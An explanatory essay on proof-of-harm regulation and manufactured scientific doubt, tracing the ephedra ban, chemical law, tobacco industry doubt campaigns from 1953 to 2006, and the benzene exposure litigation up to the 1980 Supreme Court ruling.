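# Manufactured Doubt and Proof-of-Harm Rules, from Tobacco to AI

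## What a proof-of-harm rule requires and how doubt delays it

A proof-of-harm rule lets a government restrict a product only after someone other than its seller has shown that it causes harm. Until then the product stays on sale. American law has long treated dietary supplements and most industrial chemicals roughly this way, but it keeps new medicines off the market until their makers show that they are safe.

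Under a proof-of-harm rule, a company can keep selling its product while the evidence is inconclusive, so it can profit from prolonging doubt about harm even if it expects the evidence to go against it eventually. Researchers have documented this conduct in the tobacco, asbestos and fossil fuel industries, among others. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) expect much the same from the makers of social media, search engines and AI. Whether AI companies actually do this is an open question.

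### Who must prove, and how much

The burden of proof determines which side must establish a point, and so which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how strong that side's evidence must be. The glossary of the DC Courts distinguishes the two, though people often confuse them. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff carries the burden, and the usual standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. A legislature can change either one without changing the other.

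Under the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker must submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The FDA must refuse approval if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency has too little information to tell. A lack of evidence therefore counts against the seller, even after approval. If new evidence means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe, the FDA must withdraw it. The standard is somewhat flexible, although the burden of proof stays with the maker throughout. One good clinical trial plus confirmatory evidence can be enough to establish that a drug works, and the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*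 has a section on applying that flexibility.

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 puts the burden of proof for supplement safety on the US government, as Morton (2005) explains in *Ephedra*. The FDA can remove a supplement that presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury", but the maker need not test the product before selling it. The exception is for ingredients new to the market since October 1994. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Dietary supplements* (2017), a manufacturer must generally notify the FDA 75 days before selling one and give evidence that it can reasonably be expected to be safe. The FDA first banned a supplement in 2004, ten years after the law passed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has listed the difficulty of demonstrating a significant or unreasonable risk as one of the agency's obstacles.

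When the FDA issued that first ban, it maintained that it did not have to prove that the substance had already injured anyone, as The Tan Sheet reported in *DSHEA “Unreasonable Risk” Standard Does Not Require Proof Of Harm*. It did have to prove a risk, which is easier, but the government still bears the burden of proof, and the product stays on the market if the evidence is insufficient.

American and European chemical laws also placed the burden of proof differently. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) compared the American Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) with the European Union's REACH regulation. The American law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to demonstrate that a chemical posed a risk, while REACH generally required companies to ensure that their chemicals did not. The EPA also needed some evidence about a chemical before it could order a company to test it. It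 had to show that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or involved large-scale production and substantial exposure. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Congress reformed the law in 2016, and Hunton's *Reformed TSCA and REACH* describes a new risk-based standard with enforceable deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals.

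### From suspicion to rule

Under a proof-of-harm rule, a regulator that suspects a product is harmful must first show that it causes the harm, then estimate how large the harm is and at what exposure it occurs, and finally find a remedy worth its cost. An opponent can keep the product on sale by blocking any one of these steps. A good example of this process is the 2004 ban on ephedra, a herbal stimulant that acts much like adrenaline and that manufacturers promoted for weight loss and athletic performance.

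Suspicion usually starts with scattered reports, and the company is often the first to have them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos companies were among the first to notice what the fibre did to lungs, because the cases appeared among their own employees. If a company keeps such a finding to itself, outsiders may not know to look for a problem. Metabolife, an ephedra manufacturer, had 18,502 reports of adverse events in its files, while the FDA's file on herbal ephedra held more than 1,000.

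The causal link is the most disputed element. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared campaigns by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, by the pesticide maker Syngenta, and by a group of scientists around the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down climate change. They listed 28 tactics. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, which Goldberg and Vandenberg define as stressing flaws that barely affect the result. Four blamed other causes. Sound research can be used to do this. In an example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Coca-Cola funds research on the real link between sedentary living and obesity, which draws attention away from sugar.

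Disputes about the size of a risk are often about dose. Nutraceutical, a supplement company, argued that ephedra products giving 10 mg a day or less posed no unreasonable risk. No one had run clinical trials at that dose that could settle the question. The FDA commissioned a study from Dr Mario Inchiosa, who extrapolated from data on adrenaline and concluded that even 9 mg a day might be dangerous. In April 2005 a federal judge, Tena Campbell, lifted the FDA's ban on low doses for lack of evidence, as California Healthline's *Federal Judge Removes FDA Ban on Lower Doses of Ephedra* reported. Campbell called Inchiosa's analysis "a hypothetical mathematical model" and held that the FDA could not meet its burden of proof by stating that no safe level could be determined. An appeals court reversed her decision in August 2006, finding that the same record showed, by a preponderance of the evidence,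 an unreasonable risk at any dose. The Department of Justice's *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, a brief filed with the Supreme Court in 2007, describes both rulings.

An agency may also have to justify its remedy. Campbell had also ruled that the FDA could not weigh ephedra's risks against its benefits, because this would push the maker into proving a benefit. The appeals court held that the FDA had to weigh them and still bore the burden of proof. Chemicals law required more of the EPA, which had to consider a chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the effect of a rule on the economy. Before the reform, it also had to choose the least burdensome measure that would adequately protect against the risk. By 2009, GAO reported, the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976.

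In 1989 the EPA issued a rule phasing out most uses of asbestos, a known human carcinogen, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1991 for lack of "substantial evidence". The EPA did not ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the form of asbestos still in use, until 2024. In November 2026 the same court dismissed every challenge to that ban because no challenger had standing, the legal right to bring the case (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The court did not rule on the evidence, as Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*. Two months earlier it had sided with industry on another chemical, methylene chloride, and thrown out both the EPA's rule and the finding of risk behind it, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. The 2016 reform has not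 made these rules safe from challenge.

### Why slow and rare harms are hard to prove

The clearest way to show that a product causes a disease is to give it to a randomly chosen half of a large group and wait to see who gets sick. But scientists cannot feed people toxic chemicals to see which doses cause cancer, according to a commentary for Project Syndicate, so they look for populations that have already been exposed. In the case of ephedra, the FDA had received so many reports of serious injury and death that it thought sponsoring trials would be unethical. Yet those reports were too weak to prove that ephedra was harmful, which a trial might have done.

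The reports were weak evidence because people who have never taken ephedra also have heart attacks. Doctors can test whether a drug caused a patient's reaction by stopping the drug to see if the reaction fades, then restarting it to see if the reaction returns, but they can't do this if the patient has died. Reviewers examined the reports of death, heart attack, stroke, seizure and serious psychiatric illness. They found 22 cases following ephedra use in which the records were good enough and an adequate investigation had excluded other causes, but they did not treat even those as proof.

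Studies can miss rare harms. If a product injures one user in 1,000, the chance that a study of 1,000 users contains no injuries is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The lecture notes *Detecting a single event* (2013) show that when a study of 1,000 people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. One or two cases would not settle much either, since they might have happened without the product.

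The controlled trials of ephedra, even combined, enrolled too few people to assess any event that struck fewer than one user in 1,000. The industry put the number of users in 1999 at about 12 million, according to an FDA document, and one in 1,000 of those is 12,000 people. A product can therefore injure thousands of people even when no study has found a danger.

Slow harms are harder to prove. If a cancer takes twenty years to appear, a study five years after the product's launch will not detect it, even if the study is large and honestly conducted. By the time cases appear, people have moved house and changed jobs, and some have smoked, and each of these is another possible explanation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar problem in experiments where volunteers give up a social media platform for a few weeks. Depression or polarisation that built up over years would probably not reverse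 in that time, so a null result is weak evidence that the platform did not contribute to it.

Still, regulators can act on less than a full explanation. In 1854 the London physician John Snow mapped the homes of cholera victims, saw that they clustered around one water pump, and recommended removing its handle. Scientists took another thirty years to identify the bacterium.

### What delay is worth

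Suppose a product causes 1,000 deaths a year and earns its maker $200 million a year. Regulators are ready to ban it, but a dispute over the evidence delays them for five years. The company eventually loses on every point and the ban takes effect, but by then 5,000 people have died and the company has earned $1 billion. Any campaign that prolonged the dispute for those five years would have paid for itself if it cost less than that. If the product kills slowly, the delay causes even more deaths, because people exposed during those five years will keep dying after the ban.

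So the company only has to prolong the scientific argument, not win it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that paid scientists do not need to convince anyone that the product is safe if they can convince regulators that a controversy continues. One tobacco executive wrote in a memo that doubt was the industry's product. For the maker of a new medicine, five years of unresolved doubt would mean five years without sales, so it has every reason to finish the trials.

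Doubts raised in good faith can also delay regulation. The FDA first proposed warning labels and dose limits for ephedra in 1997. GAO, the congressional auditor, urged further investigation, and the FDA withdrew part of the proposal. Some of the argument in those years came from companies such as Nutraceutical, but GAO had nothing to sell. Ephedra stayed on sale until the FDA banned it after a seven-year investigation, by which time the agency had linked it to 155 deaths.

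The opposite mistake, restricting a useful product, also does harm, which can be calculated the same way. If a medicine would save 1,000 lives a year and its approval takes five years longer than it should, 5,000 people die waiting. A ban based on thin evidence can also take away something useful. People taking ephedra or ephedrine lost about two pounds a month more than people on a placebo, for up to six months. The FDA judged that too modest to justify the risk of a stroke. A commentary in The Washington Times (2005) objected that informed consumers might have decided differently. Regulators can also restrict a product without banning it. *Efficacy and safety of ephedra-containing oral medications* describes how ephedra remains a regulated prescription medicine in East Asia. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are hard on industry, write that policies threatening an industry's profits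 should follow clear evidence of harm and a lack of good alternatives. Where to put the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm, and that will differ from one product to another.

### Manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or prolongs beyond what the evidence supports. Goldberg and Vandenberg define it more narrowly, as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. The first definition also covers a company that publishes only true statements but selects them to mislead.

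Manufactured doubt requires both intent and excess. A toxicologist who objects that a study of 200 workers is too small to detect a rare cancer is doing ordinary science, even if the manufacturer pays for the objection, as long as it is correct. A scientist who goes on doubting long after the evidence has come in may be stubborn but sincere. A company manufactures doubt when it has its own data that answer the objection, withholds them, and presses the objection anyway to gain time.

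Manufactured doubt and honest objections can look alike from outside. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that they could not always determine an organisation's intent and had to rely on their reading of other authors' accounts. All five of their groups attacked the design of studies, which peer reviewers also routinely criticise. And they chose groups whose campaigns were already well documented, so their list cannot show how often a company with an honest objection would use the same tactics.

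## Tobacco and lung cancer, 1953 to 2006

Tobacco is the best-documented case of manufactured doubt. Lawsuits forced the American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, so historians can compare what company scientists wrote with what the companies told the public. *Written Direct*, the testimony of the Harvard historian of medicine Allan Brandt, makes that comparison. Brandt testified as a paid expert for the US government in a racketeering case that the companies lost in 2006.

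### The evidence by 1953

In 1900 American doctors hardly ever saw lung cancer. By 1935 it was killing an estimated 4,000 people a year, and a decade later nearly three times as many. Smoking had risen first, from about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 to over 1,300 in 1930 and over 3,000 in 1950. But many other things had changed too. X-rays helped doctors recognise the disease more often, more people were living long enough to get it, and cars and asphalt had spread across the country.

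In 1950 researchers published several case-control studies, which could test these explanations against each other. A case-control study compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily and doubted that cigarettes caused lung cancer, collected smoking histories from 684 lung cancer patients across the United States. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, while 27 of the others were.

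Nearly every man in the London study smoked, including 99.7 per cent of the cancer patients and 95.8 per cent of the rest. Smokers outnumbered non-smokers by 647 to 2 among the cancer patients and by 622 to 27 among the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high for the cancer patients. That figure is imprecise because only two cancer patients were non-smokers, but the cancer patients also included more heavy smokers. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, but held back their results until they had more data.

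In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported an experiment that made it harder to believe that some hidden trait led people both to smoke and to fall ill. They painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and 44 per cent of the mice developed skin cancer. This showed that the smoke contained something that could cause cancer. The experiment could not settle the question for people, because it tested concentrated tar on mouse skin and not smoke in human lungs.

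### The Frank Statement

Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, replied to the new research in 1953. He said that the public wanted to know whether anyone had proved that smoking contributes to lung cancer, and that no one had. A smoker deciding whether to quit might have asked only whether cigarettes probably cause cancer, which is a much lower standard of proof than Hahn's.

That December Hahn called the heads of the major tobacco companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York, and all but Liggett's came. They had stopped meeting in 1939, after a conviction for price fixing. The executives wanted a committee that would publicise health information. John Hill, of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, thought a campaign that only called the harm unproven would look self-interested, so he advised them to sponsor research instead. In an early assessment, the firm described its task as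 creating public confidence "in a perhaps long interim when scientific doubts must remain".

In January 1954, the tobacco companies ran an advertisement in 448 newspapers titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health their paramount responsibility and promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

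The claim about proof was defensible at the time. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found in the racketeering case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. The companies argued at trial that they had made the pledges in the Frank Statement sincerely and had kept them for decades.

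The tobacco companies' stated belief that cigarettes were harmless is harder to defend. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated several hydrocarbons from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, including a potent carcinogen, and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. By 1959 Rodgman had identified about thirty hydrocarbons, eight of which caused cancer in mice. Outside scientists had not yet reported three of the thirty.

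Brandt treats these papers as evidence that the industry's public statements contradicted its own science. But only Teague's review came before the Frank Statement, and Teague described a strong suspicion, not a proven cause. Rodgman's work is better evidence against the industry's later conduct. Critics of earlier studies had objected that researchers identified the chemicals in smoke by an unreliable method, and Rodgman wrote that his results nullified this criticism. Reynolds therefore had an answer to one of the main objections to the outside research, while the committee it helped fund went on attacking studies that found harm.

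### What the research committee funded

Public relations staff and industry executives ran much of the committee. Timothy Hartnett, its first chairman, had just retired as head of Brown & Williamson. The committee's executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific training. Tobacco company lawyers oversaw the committee's work with lawsuits in mind. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the Surgeon General's report.

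Most of its research programme dealt with the basic biology of cancer. Such work can be sound without testing whether cigarettes cause cancer. For example, a geneticist might show that one strain of mice gets lung tumours more often than another. The finding may be useful to other geneticists, but if none of the mice breathed smoke, it cannot show whether smoke causes tumours. To find that out, a scientist would have to expose animals to smoke or compare smokers with non-smokers over many years.

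The grants were useful to the industry whatever the scientists found. When Hartnett became chairman, he reminded the public that research pointed to many possible causes of cancer. A study of heredity or viruses could only lengthen that list. Hartnett also assured smokers that scientists would get all the facts as soon as possible. As long as the committee was paying for research, the companies could say that the answer was still coming.

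The council sometimes paid for a direct test. Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to tobacco smoke, and half of them developed cancer. According to an account in FAMRI's *Brion Trial*, an archive of testimony kept by a medical research foundation for flight attendants, the council wanted the smoking machine redesigned and decided that the cancers were not clear-cut because the tumours were not invasive. Invasiveness is a fair question for a pathologist, but Homburger also claimed that the council tried to stop him publishing and told him he "would never get a penny" from it again if he did. This is one man's account of a dispute with his funder, though it fits the wider pattern of control. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how industry lawyers helped to select scientific projects, and Kessler's opinion has whole sections on research and payments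 that went through lawyers.

Some of the doubt in the 1950s came from serious scientists. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that a person's genes might produce both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer. Fisher was also a paid consultant to the British tobacco industry. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of any such gene. Fisher's hypothesis deserved an answer regardless of who was paying him, but after this reply, repeating it without new evidence was no longer ordinary scientific caution.

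### "Doubt is our product"

The tobacco industry's most quoted document dates from 1969, five years after the Surgeon General's report. Its author wrote that "doubt is our product", describing doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a way to establish a controversy.

The document came from Brown & Williamson, although some popular accounts name R.J. Reynolds. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* reproduces an archive listing that places it in Brown & Williamson's records. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about corporate influence, gives the numbers stamped on the document's nine pages. The numbering continues directly into a memo by John Burgard, a Brown & Williamson vice president, who ordered the project. The advertisements that followed were for Kool, a Brown & Williamson brand. Brown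 & Williamson and R.J. Reynolds later merged, which may explain the confusion. The author is still unknown, although SourceWatch makes an educated guess that it was Robert Pittman, who worked in marketing.

The document was a plan for Brown & Williamson to print text about smoking and disease beside its cigarette advertisements, and the company tested such advertisements on focus groups. The author does not admit that cigarettes cause cancer. The author wanted the controversy to create an opening to "put across the real facts about smoking and health", and a list of objectives filed with the document calls the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". The memo is therefore strong evidence that the company wanted to create doubt, but it does little to show that its author knew the doubt was unfounded.

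Other papers are better evidence of what the company's leaders knew. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote a memo on the coming Surgeon General's report and the damage it might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes the memo as a sign that top executives already knew about the dangers of smoking.

The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, took a similar approach to Brown & Williamson's. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked there in public relations, told its president that the industry had relied on a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. According to SourceWatch, he described its first part as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer also listed support for objective research as the only way to resolve the question. A company that wanted the truth about smoking would have supported such research too,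 so the committee hid the strategy well.

### Who wrote the reviews on passive smoking

By the 1980s the dispute had spread to passive smoking, or breathing other people's smoke. Non-smokers inhale far less smoke than smokers, so any effect is smaller and harder to detect, and honest reviewers could more easily disagree.

For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Assessors who did not know the hypothesis or the authors' names scored the quality of each review. Barnes and Bero then checked whether each review's authors had taken tobacco money or joined in industry-sponsored activities.

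| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Industry ties were the only factor that still predicted the conclusion, multiplying the odds of "not harmful" by 88 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 476). The proportion of authors with ties who reached that conclusion was about seven times the proportion among authors without ties. The odds ratio is much larger because the conclusion was common among authors with ties.

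This is a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than independent studies do. It does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already thought passive smoking was harmless. Readers could be misled either way. Someone who counted all 106 reviews would have learned that 37 per cent found no harm, and might have thought experts were fairly divided. Among reviews by authors without known industry ties, the figure was 13 per cent.

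### The "sound science" coalition

At the end of 1992 the EPA classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Philip Morris and the public relations firm APCO responded in 1993 by creating The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a front group that spoke for the tobacco industry while appearing independent of it. Philip Morris funded the coalition, and a former governor of New Mexico chaired it.

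The coalition planned to discredit the EPA report without seeming to defend cigarettes. APCO wanted reporters to treat the coalition as a credible source whenever they questioned a scientific study, and wanted the public to doubt such studies "from the grassroots up". The coalition therefore also took up other subjects, including global warming, which helped hide its link to tobacco. Other industries later made the same appeal to "sound science".

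Philip Morris also tried to change the rules by which regulators judge evidence. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) traces the company's campaign for standards under which regulators would disregard any relative risk of two or less. A relative risk of two means that exposed people get a disease twice as often as unexposed people. The EPA had estimated the relative risk of lung cancer for non-smokers married to smokers at 1.19, so regulators would have disregarded that estimate under such standards.

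Epidemiologists have reason to distrust small relative risks. If people who live with smokers also eat worse, or if some of the "non-smokers" used to smoke, that alone could produce a 19 per cent difference. Researchers usually measure such errors and check whether the effect remains after accounting for them. A fixed cut-off would discard the evidence however well they did this. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year in a country with no pollution, and a pollutant that reaches everyone raises the risk by half. It would kill 5,000 more people every year, and under the proposed rule regulators could never act on the studies that showed it.

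The tobacco industry found a real weakness in the EPA's analysis. The agency had reported a 90 per cent confidence interval instead of the usual 95, which made it easier to call the result statistically significant. In 1998 a federal judge threw out the lung cancer findings, partly for this reason. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2002 because the report was not the kind of agency action a court could review. Later assessments by the World Health Organization's cancer agency and the Surgeon General confirmed the EPA's conclusion that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer.

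### How the strategy became known

For forty years outsiders could see only what the companies published. Then Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, copied the company's confidential documents and took the copies. In 1994 a sender using the name "Mr. Butts" sent several thousand pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz and others described them the next year in a series of articles that began with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

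In 1998, the companies settled with 46 states. The settlement made millions more documents public, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016). The UCSF Industry Documents Library lists 14 million from tobacco companies, too many for anyone to read. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a tool, built on the AI model Claude, for searching this library and several other corporate archives. The user selects a set of documents, and the model may draw evidence only from those. A separate program checks every quotation against the scanned text and marks any claim that comes from the model's earlier training.

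No search tool can remove the limits of archives like these. Some executives wrote memos knowing that a court might later read them, as Akselrad and Proctor point out. The archives also exist mainly because people sued, so an industry that has never faced such lawsuits will have no comparable archive, whatever its executives have written to each other.

The documents were central to the government's case. In August 2006, after a civil trial, Kessler held that the companies had broken the racketeering law through a scheme to defraud smokers. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her finding that over more than 50 years they had lied to the public and that "they suppressed research, they destroyed documents". She held Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and British American Tobacco liable, but cleared Liggett, which had not attended the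 Plaza Hotel meeting.

The penalties were light by comparison. The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler barred the companies from reviving their old research bodies and, in her *ORDER FINAL*, told them to publish corrective statements, including leaflets on cigarette packs from February 2007. The companies appealed, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids records that a unanimous court upheld her finding of liability and nearly all her remedies in May 2009. Further disputes about the statements followed, and Kessler called one round "a waste of precious time, energy, and money for all concerned", according to Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge’s opinion in the government’s RICO litigation*. The first statements appeared in newspapers and on television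 in November 2017, eleven years after her order.

### How long the delay lasted

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific conferences, attributes "significant delays" in dealing with the harm to the industry's disinformation. It does not say how long the delays were, and an exact figure may be impossible. The Surgeon General's report came in 1964, ten years after the Frank Statement, followed by warning labels in 1966 and a ban on television and radio advertising in 1971. The FDA gained authority to regulate cigarettes only in 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement.

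Manufactured doubt cannot explain all of those years. Millions of voters smoked, many of them were addicted, governments collected tobacco taxes, and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states protected the crop. For most of this period, no federal agency could have restricted cigarettes as a dangerous product, even with perfect evidence. Congress exempted tobacco from the 1976 chemicals law, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes.

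Doubt about whether smoking caused lung cancer gave smokers a reason not to quit and legislators a reason not to act. It also helped tobacco companies in court, where a sick smoker who sued had to prove that cigarettes had caused the illness. The industry also offered voluntary agreements. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a major British-based company shows that tobacco firms knew these agreements did not work and promoted them to prevent effective regulation.

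### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The 1998 settlement closed three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research. But the American litigation did not bind Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States. In September 2017 the company launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged nearly a billion dollars to it. The foundation described itself as independent and funded research on helping smokers switch to products such as e-cigarettes.

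*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) tracked the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 items. It found that the foundation's funding depended on a focus on "tobacco harm reduction", which left out measures such as higher taxes. The foundation's agreement with the company had promised freedom from the company's influence, but in 2020 they changed it to promise freedom from "improper influence". That year a journal published nine papers by the foundation's staff and grantees in a special issue. Both the journal's editor-in-chief and the guest editor had undeclared financial links to the foundation, and the publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine papers.

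Legg and colleagues conclude that the foundation resembles the bodies that the settlement closed. Their evidence of hidden ties is strong, but their comparison of strategies is weaker, because they searched for items on an existing list of corporate tactics and did not check how often research bodies without industry money would match that list. One item is research on reducing harm instead of use, which independent scientists also do. Unlike the old committee, the foundation did not dispute that cigarettes kill. It promoted alternatives that Philip Morris International also sells, some of which are probably much less harmful than smoking. The company's funding ended in 2023, and the next year the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

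## Benzene and the legal duty to prove significant risk

Cigarettes escaped regulation for decades partly because no federal agency had power over them. By 1971, however, an American agency had a legal limit on benzene in force. Everyone agreed that benzene was poisonous in large amounts, but the danger of small amounts was disputed. In 1980 the Supreme Court decided which side would lose if nobody could measure that risk.

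Benzene is a colourless liquid that evaporates quickly. It occurs naturally in crude oil and petrol, and manufacturers use it to make solvents, detergents, pesticides and plastics. American companies produced about 11 billion pounds of it in 1976, and over a million workers breathed more of it than the general public did, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980).

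Air containing 20,000 parts per million (ppm) of benzene can kill a person within minutes. Persistent exposure above 25 to 40 ppm can cause aplastic anaemia, a usually fatal failure to make enough blood cells. Changes in the blood can appear within months, so doctors recognised them early. *Leukemia and Benzene* explains that the link to leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, was harder to establish because the disease may take years to develop. The European Environment Agency traces the first published case of leukaemia linked to benzene to 1928. The patient was a pharmaceutical worker whose employer dealt with the high exposures by moving people out of the job every month.

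In 1948 a review for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, concluded that "the only absolutely safe concentration for benzene is zero". The Center for Public Integrity's *A dozen dirty documents* presents this as proof of what the industry knew. The review's reasons were that the body builds up no tolerance to benzene and that some people are much more susceptible than others. These are good reasons for caution, but a regulator could not use them to estimate how many workers would fall ill at 10 ppm.

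### Leukaemia in the Ohio rubber plants

The most important evidence came from two Ohio plants that made Pliofilm, a rubber film. *Temporal Variation in the Association between Benzene and Leukemia Mortality* describes how workers dissolved natural rubber in benzene and spread it over a conveyor, where the benzene evaporated and left the film. In *Leukemia in Benzene Workers*, Infante, Wagoner and colleagues studied people exposed there in the 1940s and followed them until 1975. They found about five times the normal risk of leukaemia, or seven more deaths than expected in a group of about 600.

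In April 1977 the researchers sent an interim report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had limited benzene to 10 ppm since 1971. The report put past exposures at the plants generally between zero and 15 ppm, which would have meant that benzene caused leukaemia at levels near the legal limit. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm the next month, but a federal appeals court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect. The exposure figures turned out to be wrong, and OSHA later conceded that the study did not show a leukaemia risk below 25 ppm.

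OSHA nevertheless made 1 ppm the permanent limit in February 1978, after 17 days of hearings. Only one study gave OSHA direct evidence of extra leukaemia at or below 10 ppm. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers who seemed never to have breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm, compared with an expected 0.2. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 900. Dow's researchers still did not attribute the deaths to benzene, because all three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens in other jobs and workers with much higher exposures had no leukaemia deaths.

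OSHA's policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. This put the burden of proof on the companies, so OSHA did not think it needed better evidence.

### The 1980 decision

The API and other industry groups challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court struck it down five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side. He held that before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. OSHA had made no such finding and had said only that the benefits of a lower limit were likely to be appreciable.

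Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2 per cent benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them significance begins. He added that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions that overstated the risk, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

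Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, replied that nobody could measure the risk at 10 ppm, or would be able to for a long time. Benzene can take from two to more than twenty years to cause leukaemia, and longer at lower doses. Employers had not monitored past exposures adequately, and few workplaces had been under 10 ppm for long. Even perfect records would have helped little because the disease is rare. At Stevens's risk of one in a thousand, Dow's 594 workers would on average suffer less than one extra death.

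Marshall concluded that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on the workers Congress had passed the law to protect. The statute required OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee" would suffer material harm to health even after a working lifetime of exposure. He wrote that requiring OSHA to quantify the risk would either "paralyze" the agency or force it to deceive the public with speculative numbers.

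The scientific evidence stayed the same, but the decision reversed its legal effect. In 1978 a company that wanted to avoid the new limit had to prove that some level of benzene was safe. After 1980 it could keep the old limit as long as OSHA could not show that the risk was significant, which gave companies a financial reason to pay for doubt about the risk of low doses.

### The case for a threshold

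Stevens had good reasons to demand a finding of significant risk. Thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. Under OSHA's policy, evidence that one of them caused cancer in animals, or in people after enormous doses, would have justified the strictest limit an industry could survive, even if the agency had not estimated how many lives, if any, the limit would save. Stevens thought that Congress could not have meant to give OSHA so much power without saying so, and that such a grant of power might be unconstitutional.

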